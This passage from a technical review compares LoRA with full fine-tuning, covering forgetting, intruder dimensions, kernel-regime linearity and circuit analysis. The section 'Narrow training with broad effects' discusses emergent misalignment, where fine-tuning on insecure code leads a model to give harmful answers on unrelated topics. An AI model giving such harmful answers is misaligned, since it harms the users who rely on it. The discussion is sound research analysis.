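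Both results can hold. Someone who tunes only for the new task will probably see LoRA forget less, but someone who also measures forgetting may do better with full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. However, a lower rate can also reduce accuracy on the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own correct answers at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001. The lower rate caused less forgetting, but the models usually failed to match the accuracy reached at the higher rate, even after ten passes through the data instead of two.

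### Do intruder dimensions cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with rank-8 adapters at several learning rates and counted intruders after each pass through the data. Models with more intruders had forgotten more, with a rank correlation of 0.971. For the Llama-2 models the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the new task in either case.

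Longer training and higher learning rates could raise both quantities without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, the researchers changed the intruders directly. In each fine-tuned matrix that had any, they took the strongest one, with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v, and rescaled it:

W_new = W' + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy on the new task, then the percentage change in forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining.

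| Training data | Rank | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math answers | 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| Math answers | 64 | +0.3 / −14.2 | −5.8 / −29.1 |
| Math answers | 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| Programming answers | 16 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −1.6 / −37.5 |
| Programming answers | 64 | +0.3 / −4.3 | −5.0 / −12.7 |
| Programming answers | 256 | −0.9 / −7.0 | −4.3 / −12.8 |

In the best-known case, a rank-256 adapter trained on math answers, scaling the intruder dimensions down to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and reduced accuracy by only 0.1%. This is also one of the most favourable cases. At rank 16, the same scaling reduced accuracy by 15%, so the intruder dimensions there did contribute to the new skill. Scaling them to 0.7 looks more useful, since it lowered forgetting in all six models and reduced accuracy by at most 2.7%.

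As a control, the researchers shrank a neighbouring singular vector in RoBERTa that came from pretraining. Forgetting rose, which shows that shrinking just any strong direction doesn't help. But a pretrained direction holds some of what the model already knew, so shrinking it would be likely to do damage. A stricter control would shrink the whole LoRA update until accuracy fell by the same amount as in the main experiment, and then compare the forgetting.

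The intruders also account for only part of the forgetting. At rank 1, each matrix's update has a single piece, so in any matrix that has an intruder, scaling it by 0.1 should undo most of the update. In the rank-1 RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, this removed 13.3% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 18.7%. Shuttleworth and colleagues note that some matrices have no intruder, and that removing one doesn't restore the pretrained matrix exactly.

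Full fine-tuning is an even clearer sign that forgetting has other causes. It produces almost no intruders, yet it usually forgets more than LoRA.

### Is the update simply too strong?

The number of intruders depends heavily on training settings. In the RoBERTa runs on MNLI, higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting but similar final accuracy. At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, which the researchers ran at only one rate, 0.00001.

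The scaling factor α matters as well. With α = 2r, the RoBERTa adapters of rank 64 had few or no intruders. With α fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruders and forgot more, although accuracy on the new tasks was about the same. The fixed α also limited the effective rank of the updates in high-rank adapters. At rank 768, it stayed below 50, compared with more than 100 when α was 2r.

The RoBERTa experiments changed the learning rate along with the rank, so we can't conclude from them that a high rank prevents intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of α and the learning rate constant and set α = 2r, so the rank-1 adapter trained at a rate of 0.0012 and the rank-64 adapter at about 0.00002. The low-rank adapters may have had more intruders partly because they were trained with much larger steps.

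Xie and Alanwar predicted how strong an update must be to create an intruder, using only the singular values of the pretrained matrix and the strength of the update's largest piece. Their prediction came within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices, but assigning every matrix the median threshold measured for its adapter did equally well. Their result on forgetting is more useful. When they gradually strengthened 16 finished adapters, perplexity on Wikipedia text began to rise sharply at around 0.8 to 2.3 times the adapter's median threshold.

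They then tested whether the location of the change matters or only its size. They strengthened either the matrices predicted to be above their thresholds or those predicted to be below, adding the same total norm each time. In Mistral, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the first group and to 39 when they strengthened the second. In Qwen it rose by 4.20 and 2.69, and the difference in Llama was similarly small. The location therefore matters, but the large difference comes only from Mistral, a fragile model, with its adapter at twice the normal strength.

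At normal strength, the simpler remedy of halving the learning rate cut the share of Mistral's matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. It also reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12, with no loss on grade-school math. Lowering α by the same factor for every matrix worked about as well as using the theory to set it separately for each one. Halving the learning rate made little difference for Qwen, which had few intruders to begin with.

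The step-size objection is largely right about the cause of intruder dimensions, since a gentler run often avoids most of them. They still matter because they indicate where a strong update does damage. The form of the update also seems to contribute. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A and trained only B, the number of intruder dimensions fell sharply.

### Training on several tasks in a row

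Small amounts of damage can add up when a model learns one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, beginning with MNLI and ending with fact-checking. After each task they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. They then tested the model on every task, after retraining only that task's final classification layer.

In this experiment, LoRA and full fine-tuning began with equal accuracy on MNLI, but LoRA then lost earlier skills faster at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task added new intruder dimensions to the LoRA-tuned matrices, while the fully fine-tuned matrices kept most of their original structure. The higher learning rates used for the low ranks may again have contributed to the forgetting. The researchers recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task, which avoids the build-up of intruder dimensions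 but requires the user to choose the right adapter for each input.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the reverse with BERT-Base, a similar model. Over five runs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Since LoRA forgot so little, it must have learned less from each task. Differences in learning rate, or in whether the adapters are merged or kept separate, could produce such a reversal.

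### Forgetting and the change in outputs

Changes in a model's outputs could explain forgetting under both low-rank and full fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that RL forgot less than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task. Of the quantities they tried, KL divergence from the base model on the new task best predicted forgetting for both RL and SFT.

They tested this most thoroughly on a small image network. The network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for curves based on three measures of the weight change. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

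A further experiment suggests that forgetting depends on how close the model stays to the base model rather than on whether it is trained with RL. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the base model gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. The closest fully correct distribution gives 0.75 to "4" and 0.25 to "8". SFT on labels drawn from such distributions caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT with every even digit labelled "0" moved the model much further from the base model and caused more forgetting.

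Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with SFT, not LoRA with full fine-tuning, so the evidence for applying their theory to LoRA is indirect. A survey by He and colleagues cites a study of instruction tuning in which LoRA shifted token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem from their models. Fully fine-tuned models produced fewer distinct solutions than the base model, and LoRA models fell in between. If LoRA usually changes outputs less, the theory correctly predicts that LoRA usually causes less forgetting.

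KL divergence explains the overall pattern better than intruders do, because it also applies to full fine-tuning. The two accounts may be compatible, though, since shrinking an intruder could reduce forgetting by bringing the model's outputs closer to the base model's. Measuring KL divergence at each value of λ would test this. It would also help to know whether LoRA and full fine-tuning forget the same amount at the same KL divergence.

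*Retaining by Doing* reports exceptions that this account has yet to explain. In one, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on general-knowledge questions, using either its own earlier answers or those of a larger model. The larger model's answers led to three times the divergence (9.2 against 3.0) but slightly less forgetting (11.9 points against 14.0).

### Ways to reduce forgetting

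Some methods restrict which directions an adapter can use. MiLoRA uses the smallest components of W, on the assumption that pretrained knowledge depends on them least. *Least but not Last* (2026) argues for intermediate components instead.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, measure sensitivity more directly. Before fine-tuning, they use a small sample of general data to estimate how much the model's loss on that data would rise if each adapter parameter moved. Training then adds a penalty proportional to

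Σ fᵢ(aᵢ − aᵢ⁰)²

Here aᵢ is an adapter parameter, aᵢ⁰ its starting value and fᵢ its estimated sensitivity. If two parameters with sensitivities 100 and 1 both move by 0.1, they add 1 and 0.01 to the sum. The adapter can still learn, but mostly through changes that do little harm to the old abilities. When the researchers trained a Llama model on math, this method gave a better trade-off than plain LoRA or methods that choose directions by singular vectors.

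The method in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* updates only selected slots in a memory layer. One version raised accuracy on medical questions from 34.4% to 36.9%, about half of LoRA's gain, and left trivia accuracy almost unchanged.

Changing the training data can help more than changing the adapter. Chen and colleagues report that SFT on an arithmetic puzzle raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the puzzle by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. RL raised accuracy on the puzzle by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. They attribute most of RL's advantage to training on answers the model has just written. In other tests, on instruction following and general knowledge, they had Qwen models write new answers before each pass of SFT and trained them on the correct ones. The models reached about the same accuracy as with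 ordinary SFT, or higher, and forgot little or nothing.

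## Does fine-tuning behave like a small perturbation of the model's function?

If fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, it can be described by a linear approximation. In this approximation, each output changes in proportion to the change in the weights, and the pretrained model's gradients determine the effect of training on any example. The approximation fits some small classification tasks and the start of LoRA training quite well, but it fits harder tasks and longer training less well. Even where it holds, a model's behaviour can change a great deal.

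### The linear approximation

Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights written as one long list, and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Let f(x; θ) be one output of the network for the input x, such as the score of a particular word. The first-order approximation is

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δ

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The linear approximation ignores curvature, including interactions between weights. Suppose the output is the product of two weights that both start at 1. Raising each by 0.01 makes the output 1.0201, and the approximation gives 1.02. Raising each by 1 makes the output 4, but the approximation gives 3. The error depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the function curves in that direction, so a low rank does not make it small.

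Now write gᵢ for the gradient on input i, and take one step of gradient descent on a single example j. If η is the learning rate and χⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, the weights move by −ηχⱼgⱼ. The output on any input i then moves by

−ηχⱼ(gᵢ·gⱼ) = −ηχⱼK(i, j)

The neural tangent kernel, K(i, j) = gᵢ·gⱼ, measures how strongly training on input j affects the output on input i. For example, if the gradients are g₁ = (1, 2), g₂ = (2, 1) and g₃ = (2, −1), then K(1, 2) = 4 and K(1, 3) = 0. Training on the first input therefore also changes the output on the second, but not on the third.

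If the gradients stay nearly the same throughout training, so does the kernel, and the network is in the kernel (or "lazy") regime. One could then compute K before training and use it to predict the fine-tuned output, which would be the pretrained output plus a weighted sum of K(i, j) over the training examples. Finding the weights is an ordinary regression problem. The network would keep its old features and only combine them differently. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the opposite "rich" regime, in which training produces new representations specific to the task.

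The first proofs that training stays in the kernel regime were for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that real networks often operate far from this limit. Pretrained weights aren't random either, so only experiments can show whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime.

### Tests on small classification tasks

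Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran such experiments on RoBERTa-Base. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label, and rewrote each task as a fill-in-the-blank problem. For instance, they added "It was" and a blank after a film review, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

They computed the kernel from the pretrained model, solved the regression problem, and compared the result with real fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five random samples of 64 examples per label. Fine-tuning used plain gradient descent.

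| Task | Before training | Kernel | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 79.0 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| MR, film reviews | 71.9 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| CR, product reviews | 86.2 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another | 53.1 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| MNLI, the same with three labels | 48.1 | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| SNLI, the same with three labels | 49.8 | 65.5 | 77.3 |
| TREC, type of question | 27.4 | 77.8 | 93.2 |

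On reviews, the kernel did as well as fine-tuning. On TREC and SNLI, it fell more than ten points short.

A good kernel score shows that the old features are enough for the task, but fine-tuning might still reach a different solution. Malladi and colleagues therefore also put the fine-tuned weights into the linear formula and tested the resulting model. With weights trained by the Adam optimiser, this linearised model scored 88.6% on SST-2, close to the fine-tuned model's 89.3%. On SNLI it scored 56.9%, against 76.9% for the fine-tuned model, so most of fine-tuning's gain there came from effects that the linear formula leaves out.

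The two tests can give different results. On AG News, where the task is to classify news stories by topic, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough, but the rate that scored best was larger and took the model out of the kernel regime.

They count eight of the 14 tasks as showing kernel behaviour. The standard is fairly loose, since a task could qualify if the linearised model recovered half the improvement from fine-tuning. They chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying scores.

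### The role of the prompt

The kernel's performance depended heavily on the fill-in-the-blank prompt. With the prompt, the kernel scored slightly higher than fine-tuning on MR. When Malladi and colleagues replaced the prompt with a new classification layer on top of the network, the kernel scored 73.6% and fine-tuning scored 83.4%. The kernel also did poorly on reviews when the prompt was only a blank, without the words "It was".

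They argue that a good prompt turns the task into a case of what the model learned in pretraining. The model's errors are then small from the start, and correcting them takes only a small change in the weights. They prove a version of this for very wide networks, assuming that a wide enough pretrained model would solve the prompted task perfectly without fine-tuning. The failures are partly consistent with this explanation. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and the MNLI prompt joined two sentences with "Maybe", which was often ungrammatical.

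How well a pretrained model does before fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict whether its fine-tuning will be close to linear. On RTE, the pretrained model was barely better than guessing, yet the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning. On MNLI and SNLI, the model started well above the 33% expected from guessing, and the kernel still did badly.

These are also very small training sets. On SST-5, a task of rating film reviews on a five-point scale, the kernel scored 46.0% and fine-tuning 45.8% with 64 examples per label. With 512 examples per label, the kernel scored 49.8% and fine-tuning 53.5%. But on TREC the gap narrowed from 15.4 points to 9.0, so more data doesn't always make the kernel a worse approximation of fine-tuning.

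### Why LoRA starts out like full fine-tuning

The kernel also explains how a low-rank update can have nearly the same effect as an unrestricted one. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W, and leave out the factor α/r. The gradient for B is then GAᵀ. Only B moves at the first step, so the change in the adapted matrix is

ΔW = BA = −ηGAᵀA

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −ηG. If the entries of A are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/r, the matrix AᵀA equals the identity matrix on average. (A different variance multiplies the step by a constant, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.) So on average, LoRA takes the same step as full fine-tuning.

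But any single draw of A gives a very different step. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, the LoRA step is typically about 16 times as long as the full step, and the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.06, so the two updates look almost unrelated.

Their effects on the outputs are much closer. If Gᵢ and Gⱼ are the gradients of the outputs on inputs i and j, the kernel for LoRA's first step is

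K_LoRA(i, j) = (GᵢAᵀ)·(GⱼAᵀ)

Multiplying by Aᵀ replaces each row of 4,096 numbers with 16 random combinations of them. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such random projections roughly preserve dot products, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. K_LoRA(i, j) is therefore close to Gᵢ·Gⱼ, the kernel for full fine-tuning. Most of the extra length of the LoRA step lies in directions that hardly matter for these inputs.

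The errors also average out over the network. In the simplest case, where a gradient comes from a single token, the typical error in K(i, i) for one matrix is √(2/r), which is 50% at rank 8 and 141% at rank 1. But Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices in its layers, each with its own random A. If they all contribute equally, the typical error in the total is about 9% at rank 1 and 3% at rank 8. This may partly explain why Thinking Machines found the same learning curves for every rank at the start of training.

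Malladi and colleagues prove that the two kernels nearly agree when the rank is high enough. They add that this explains LoRA's success only on tasks where full fine-tuning is in the kernel regime. Their proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while most people train LoRA with Adam. Adam rescales the gradient of each entry of B separately, so the LoRA step is no longer a simple projection of the full fine-tuning step.

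The directions of A's rows matter as well as their lengths. In their work on RL, Zhang and colleagues show that, when B is zero, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is smallest if the rows of A are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. AᵀA then leaves r directions unchanged and removes the rest.

### The layers that dominate the kernel

The kernel of a whole network is the sum of the kernels of its weight matrices. Matrices with more weights add more terms to the dot product, so they usually influence the kernel most. Thinking Machines offer this as one possible explanation for the weak results of attention-only adapters. LoRA's kernel can match the full kernel only if the adapters cover the matrices that account for most of it, and in Llama-3.1-8B the attention matrices hold only about 19% of the weights in the transformer layers.

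This argument is incomplete, because if leaving out the MLP only made every entry of the kernel five times smaller, a learning rate five times higher would make up for it. Attention-only adapters do worse in the kernel regime only if the attention layers' part of the kernel also differs from the MLP's in which examples it makes similar. We can't tell whether it does by counting parameters, and gradients may be much larger in some layers than in others. For instance, training only the biases works well on some tasks, although biases are a tiny share of the parameters.

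### What rank is enough in the kernel regime?

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, ask how high the rank has to be if the network really is linear in its weights. Suppose there are N training examples and K outputs for each. They prove that full fine-tuning then always has a best solution with a rank r that satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN

The rank grows only with the square root of the amount of data. Each training output puts one linear condition on the update. As long as the update has more degrees of freedom than there are conditions, we can adjust it without changing any training output until its rank drops by one, and then repeat.

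A 2×2 update with rows (w, x) and (y, z) illustrates this. Suppose the data require z = −4 and x + y = 0. The formula guarantees a rank-one solution, and the rows (1, 2) and (−2, −4) give one. Now suppose there are three conditions instead: w = 1, z = 4 and x + y = 0. A rank-one matrix must satisfy wz = xy, which here means 4 = −x². No real x satisfies this, so the update needs rank two, which the formula allows.

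Even when a solution exists, training may not find it. LoRA trains the product BA, so its loss can have spurious local minima, where no small change to A or B lowers the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Jang and colleagues prove that there are none once r(r + 1)/2 exceeds KN. Their proof requires adding a tiny random term to the loss, which barely changes the best solution.

With 32 examples and two labels, KN is 64, so rank 11 is enough. In experiments of this size on a linearised RoBERTa, LoRA reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning, but lower ranks took longer. The same happened with an image model and a speech model. Jang and colleagues suspect that low ranks create flat regions in which training slows down. A very low rank may therefore lengthen training even when it doesn't rule out a good solution.

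The guarantee covers the worst case, and a much lower rank is often enough. A rank-one update to a single 768 × 768 matrix already has 1,535 free parameters to satisfy 64 conditions. The theorem is of little use for training on text. Even if each token added only one condition, r(r + 1)/2 is only 8.4 million at r = 4,096. Biderman and colleagues trained on 73 million tokens of programming answers, so the theorem can't explain why rank 256 was enough for them.

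Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, don't require the network to be linear. They assume instead that the best solution has some low rank r*, and that the curvature of the loss along low-rank directions always lies between two positive numbers, α and β. (This α has nothing to do with LoRA's scaling factor.) Their condition for one adapted matrix simplifies to

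r/r* > (β/α − 1)²

A rank more than four times r* rules out spurious minima if the curvature varies by a factor of 3, but the rank has to be over 100 times r* if it varies by a factor of 11. The assumption of positive curvature is also strong. When a matrix has more rows than there are training outputs, some rank-one update leaves all those outputs unchanged to first order. In a linear network, the curvature in that direction is zero, so the assumption fails.

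Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, compare LoRA with full fine-tuning by their predictions rather than their weights. They point out that different updates can give similar predictions, and that small differences in weights can change the outputs a lot. In the kernel regime, the gap between the two methods' predictions on the training data is the part of the pretrained model's error that full fine-tuning can correct and the adapter can't. They choose the starting values of A and B to make this part small, and report faster training and better scores than other LoRA variants on standard language tasks. As with earlier variants, some of that lead could come from how well each method's learning rate suited it.

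### How training leaves the kernel regime

LoRA leaves the kernel regime even if the network itself is perfectly linear in W. Once B is no longer zero, changes to A matter too, and the kernel gains a second term:

K_LoRA(i, j) = (GᵢAᵀ)·(GⱼAᵀ) + (BᵀGᵢ)·(BᵀGⱼ)

The second term grows with B. Thinking Machines found that by the end of their supervised runs, the largest singular values of the B matrices exceeded those of the A matrices. They explain that this growth raises the effective learning rate during training, so short runs need a higher rate from the start.

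They also tried to derive the ratio of LoRA's best learning rate to that of full fine-tuning, using full-rank LoRA for the comparison. They calculated that the ratio should equal the model's width divided by 2α, where α is LoRA's scaling factor. For a width of 4,096 and an α of 32, that would be 64, but the ratio in their experiments was about 10 regardless of the model.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried to keep training in the kernel regime by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. They trained RoBERTa-Base with LoRA and compared it with a linearised version of the same model. The table shows their results on SST-2. A penalty of 0 means ordinary LoRA.

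| Penalty | Distance moved | KL divergence from the linearised model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| 0 | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6 |

Strong penalties brought the two models closer together, and only the strongest noticeably reduced accuracy. However, lowering the penalty from 1 to 0 let the weights move almost five times as far but hardly changed the divergence.

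The divergences are also large for a task with two answers. If they are averages per example in natural logarithms, 0.54 is roughly the divergence between a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.55. These results therefore don't fully support the paper's title. Part of the divergence may come from LoRA's product form, since the linearised model is linear in A and B and not just in W.

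Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict results before training, from only 32 examples. They calculated its condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue (with a small constant added to both). With adapters on the key matrices of three layers, the condition number was 2,320 for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 451, 39 and 10 for three sets of reviews. Accuracy rose as the condition number fell, from 73.3% to 89.5%. The condition number was less useful for choosing which layers to train. On Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 across different choices of layers and matrices, but accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

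### Adding updates together

Task arithmetic combines skills by adding weight changes. Subtracting the pretrained weights from those of a model fine-tuned on one task gives a "task vector" τ₁, a second task gives τ₂ in the same way, and both are added to the pretrained weights. If the model's output were linear in its weights, the combined effect on any input would be exactly the sum of the two separate effects. In a real network, the updates can interact. In the earlier example, where the output is the product of two weights, suppose τ₁ raises the first weight from 1 to 1.5 and τ₂ does the same to the second. Each alone raises the output by 0.5, but together they raise it by 1.25.

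Linearity isn't enough for task arithmetic to work. The second task vector must also have little effect on inputs from the first task, a property known as weight disentanglement. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), this property emerges during pretraining.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) reports that putting ordinary task vectors into the linear formula gave models that were better disentangled than the actual fine-tuned models but did worse on each single task. Ordinary fine-tuning must therefore have relied partly on nonlinear effects. Training the linearised model directly reduced this loss of accuracy and kept the disentanglement, so adding its task vectors worked better than adding ordinary ones. The nonlinear part of fine-tuning thus seems to help with the task being trained while making the update harder to combine with others.

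### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) re-examines how robust this effect is, building on earlier work that demonstrated it with a rank-1 adapter. Such a broad change in behavior from a rank-1 update looks like strong evidence against the view that fine-tuning is a small perturbation of the model's function.

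The rank-1 adapter in *An Emergent Mirage* makes large updates despite its low rank. Its α is 256, so the factor α/r multiplies BA by 256. The paper's rank-32 adapters use half the learning rate and an α of 64, which gives a factor of 2. Adam's first step moves every entry of B by about the learning rate. If A starts at the same scale in both cases, the first step changes the matrix with the rank-1 adapter about 45 times as much as it changes each matrix with a rank-32 adapter.

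A linear model can also show broad effects. Suppose the gradient for a harmful training answer is (1, 1). The first entry is for a weight that affects only code, and the second is for a weight that makes harmful answers more likely on any topic. A harmful answer to an unrelated medical question has the gradient (0, 1). The kernel between the two answers is 1, and the kernel of the training answer with itself is 2, so each training step raises the medical answer's score half as much as the training answer's.

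A sudden change in behaviour during training would not prove that the scores change nonlinearly either. Suppose the score of a harmful answer starts 6 points below that of a harmless one, and each training step raises it by 0.1. The probability of the harmful answer is 0.2% at the start, 12% after 40 steps and 88% after 80. A model that always picks the more likely answer switches abruptly to the harmful one after 60 steps, even though the score rises at a constant rate.

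The robot that Tcheng and Zhu trained to carry objects higher shows a similar contrast. Scaling down the finished update reduced the gain in height roughly in proportion but restored nearly all of the success the robot had lost on other tasks.

A direct test for emergent misalignment would be to put the fine-tuned weights into the linear formula, as Malladi and colleagues did for classification, and see whether the linearised model still gives harmful answers.

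### Which parts of fine-tuning are close to linear?

The evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear is strongest for the first steps of training, and for tasks with a few dozen examples per label where a prompt makes the task resemble pretraining. Even there, it comes mostly from RoBERTa-Base, a small model that fills in single missing words. Full fine-tuning on SNLI and TREC was clearly nonlinear with only 64 examples per label, and in longer LoRA training the kernel changes as the matrix B grows.

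Large models trained with RL might be closer to linear than those trained with SFT, because their weights moved far less in Cai and colleagues' comparison. But the distance weights moved, taken alone, predicted linearity poorly in the SST-2 experiment, and we can't infer from it how much of the gain from RL a linearised model would keep.

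## Does fine-tuning build new mechanisms or adjust existing ones?

Most studies that compare a network's components before and after fine-tuning find that the same ones still do the task, often more strongly. Studies that track the connections between components report much more change, and some find components that take part only after fine-tuning. The two groups of studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things on different tasks.

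### How researchers find a circuit

Each attention block contains many heads that work in parallel, each with its own slices of the query, key, value and output matrices. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads in total. Every head and MLP block adds its output to a token's vector, and later blocks read the sum. We can therefore draw a model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. A task's circuit is part of this graph.

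Activation patching shows which nodes matter for a task. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which box a question asks about. They then repeat the first run, replacing one head's output with its output from the second. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the head carries information needed for the task. Path patching changes only what one node passes to another.

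Large models have too many edges to patch one by one, so edge attribution patching estimates their effects from gradients. A common version scores each edge as

score = |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · average gradient|

Here e is the activation that passes along the edge in each run, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with e. The average covers several points between the two activations because the gradient at either end can give a wrong estimate. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 1), and x is 0 in one run and 3 in the other. The output changes by 2. The gradient at x = 0 is 0, which predicts no change, and the gradient at x = 3 is 1, which predicts a change of 3. The average gradient over the whole path is 2/3, which predicts the correct change of 2.

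Researchers keep the highest-scoring nodes or edges and switch off the rest, often by replacing each output with its average over many prompts. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains.

Researchers can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version by running the base model's circuit inside the fine-tuned model, or by finding a circuit in each and counting the parts they share. A third method, cross-model activation patching, runs both models on the same prompt and copies a component's output from one to the other. If copying a head's output from the fine-tuned model improves the base model's answer, the rest of the base model can already use that output.

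### The same heads before and after

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A prompt lists which object is in each of seven boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them. Path patching and pruning identified a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. Some heads determine the position of the correct object in the prompt, others pass that position on, and a last group retrieves the object from that position.

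The researchers then kept only these 72 heads and all the MLP blocks in three fine-tuned versions of the model. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
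| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

The original heads keep 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, so the original circuit survives. But those heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points of accuracy that arithmetic training added. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

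Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level, so the base model could use the improved outputs without any fine-tuning. Those outputs also depend on earlier layers of the fine-tuned model, so this result doesn't show that training improved the heads themselves.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small directly on the task they were examining, indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Ana and Tom went out, Ana gave the keys to" with "Tom". Before this training, the right name already scored about 3.5 higher than the wrong one, or odds of roughly 30 to 1 in its favor. The lead grew to 11.6 after three passes through the data and 26.8 after 100.

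Chhabra and colleagues found no new mechanism behind this growth. Heads that copy the right name paid less attention to the wrong one and wrote the right one more strongly. Other heads joined the circuit in existing roles. One had been a backup, which copies the name mainly when the usual heads are missing, and it became a regular copier. After 100 passes, the added heads contributed only 0.4 of the circuit's lead of 26.7. However, GPT-2 could already do the task, so training could do little more than make it more confident.

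The task alone doesn't determine which attention heads matter most. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examines the same task in separately pretrained models and reports that the type of head that matters most differs across GPT-2 small, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. So when a fine-tuned model relies on the same heads as its base model, it is probably because it started from the same weights.

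### A wrapper around an old ability

Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms a large model contains. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by using Tracr, software that turns a program into transformer weights. They also trained small models on artificial grammars.

In one experiment, the original model counts one letter, such as a, and fine-tuning teaches it to count another, such as b. If the researchers give every training string exactly two more b's than a's, the model can take a shortcut by counting a's and adding 2. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the new behaviour is g(f(x)). The shortcut fails on strings that don't have exactly two more b's than a's.

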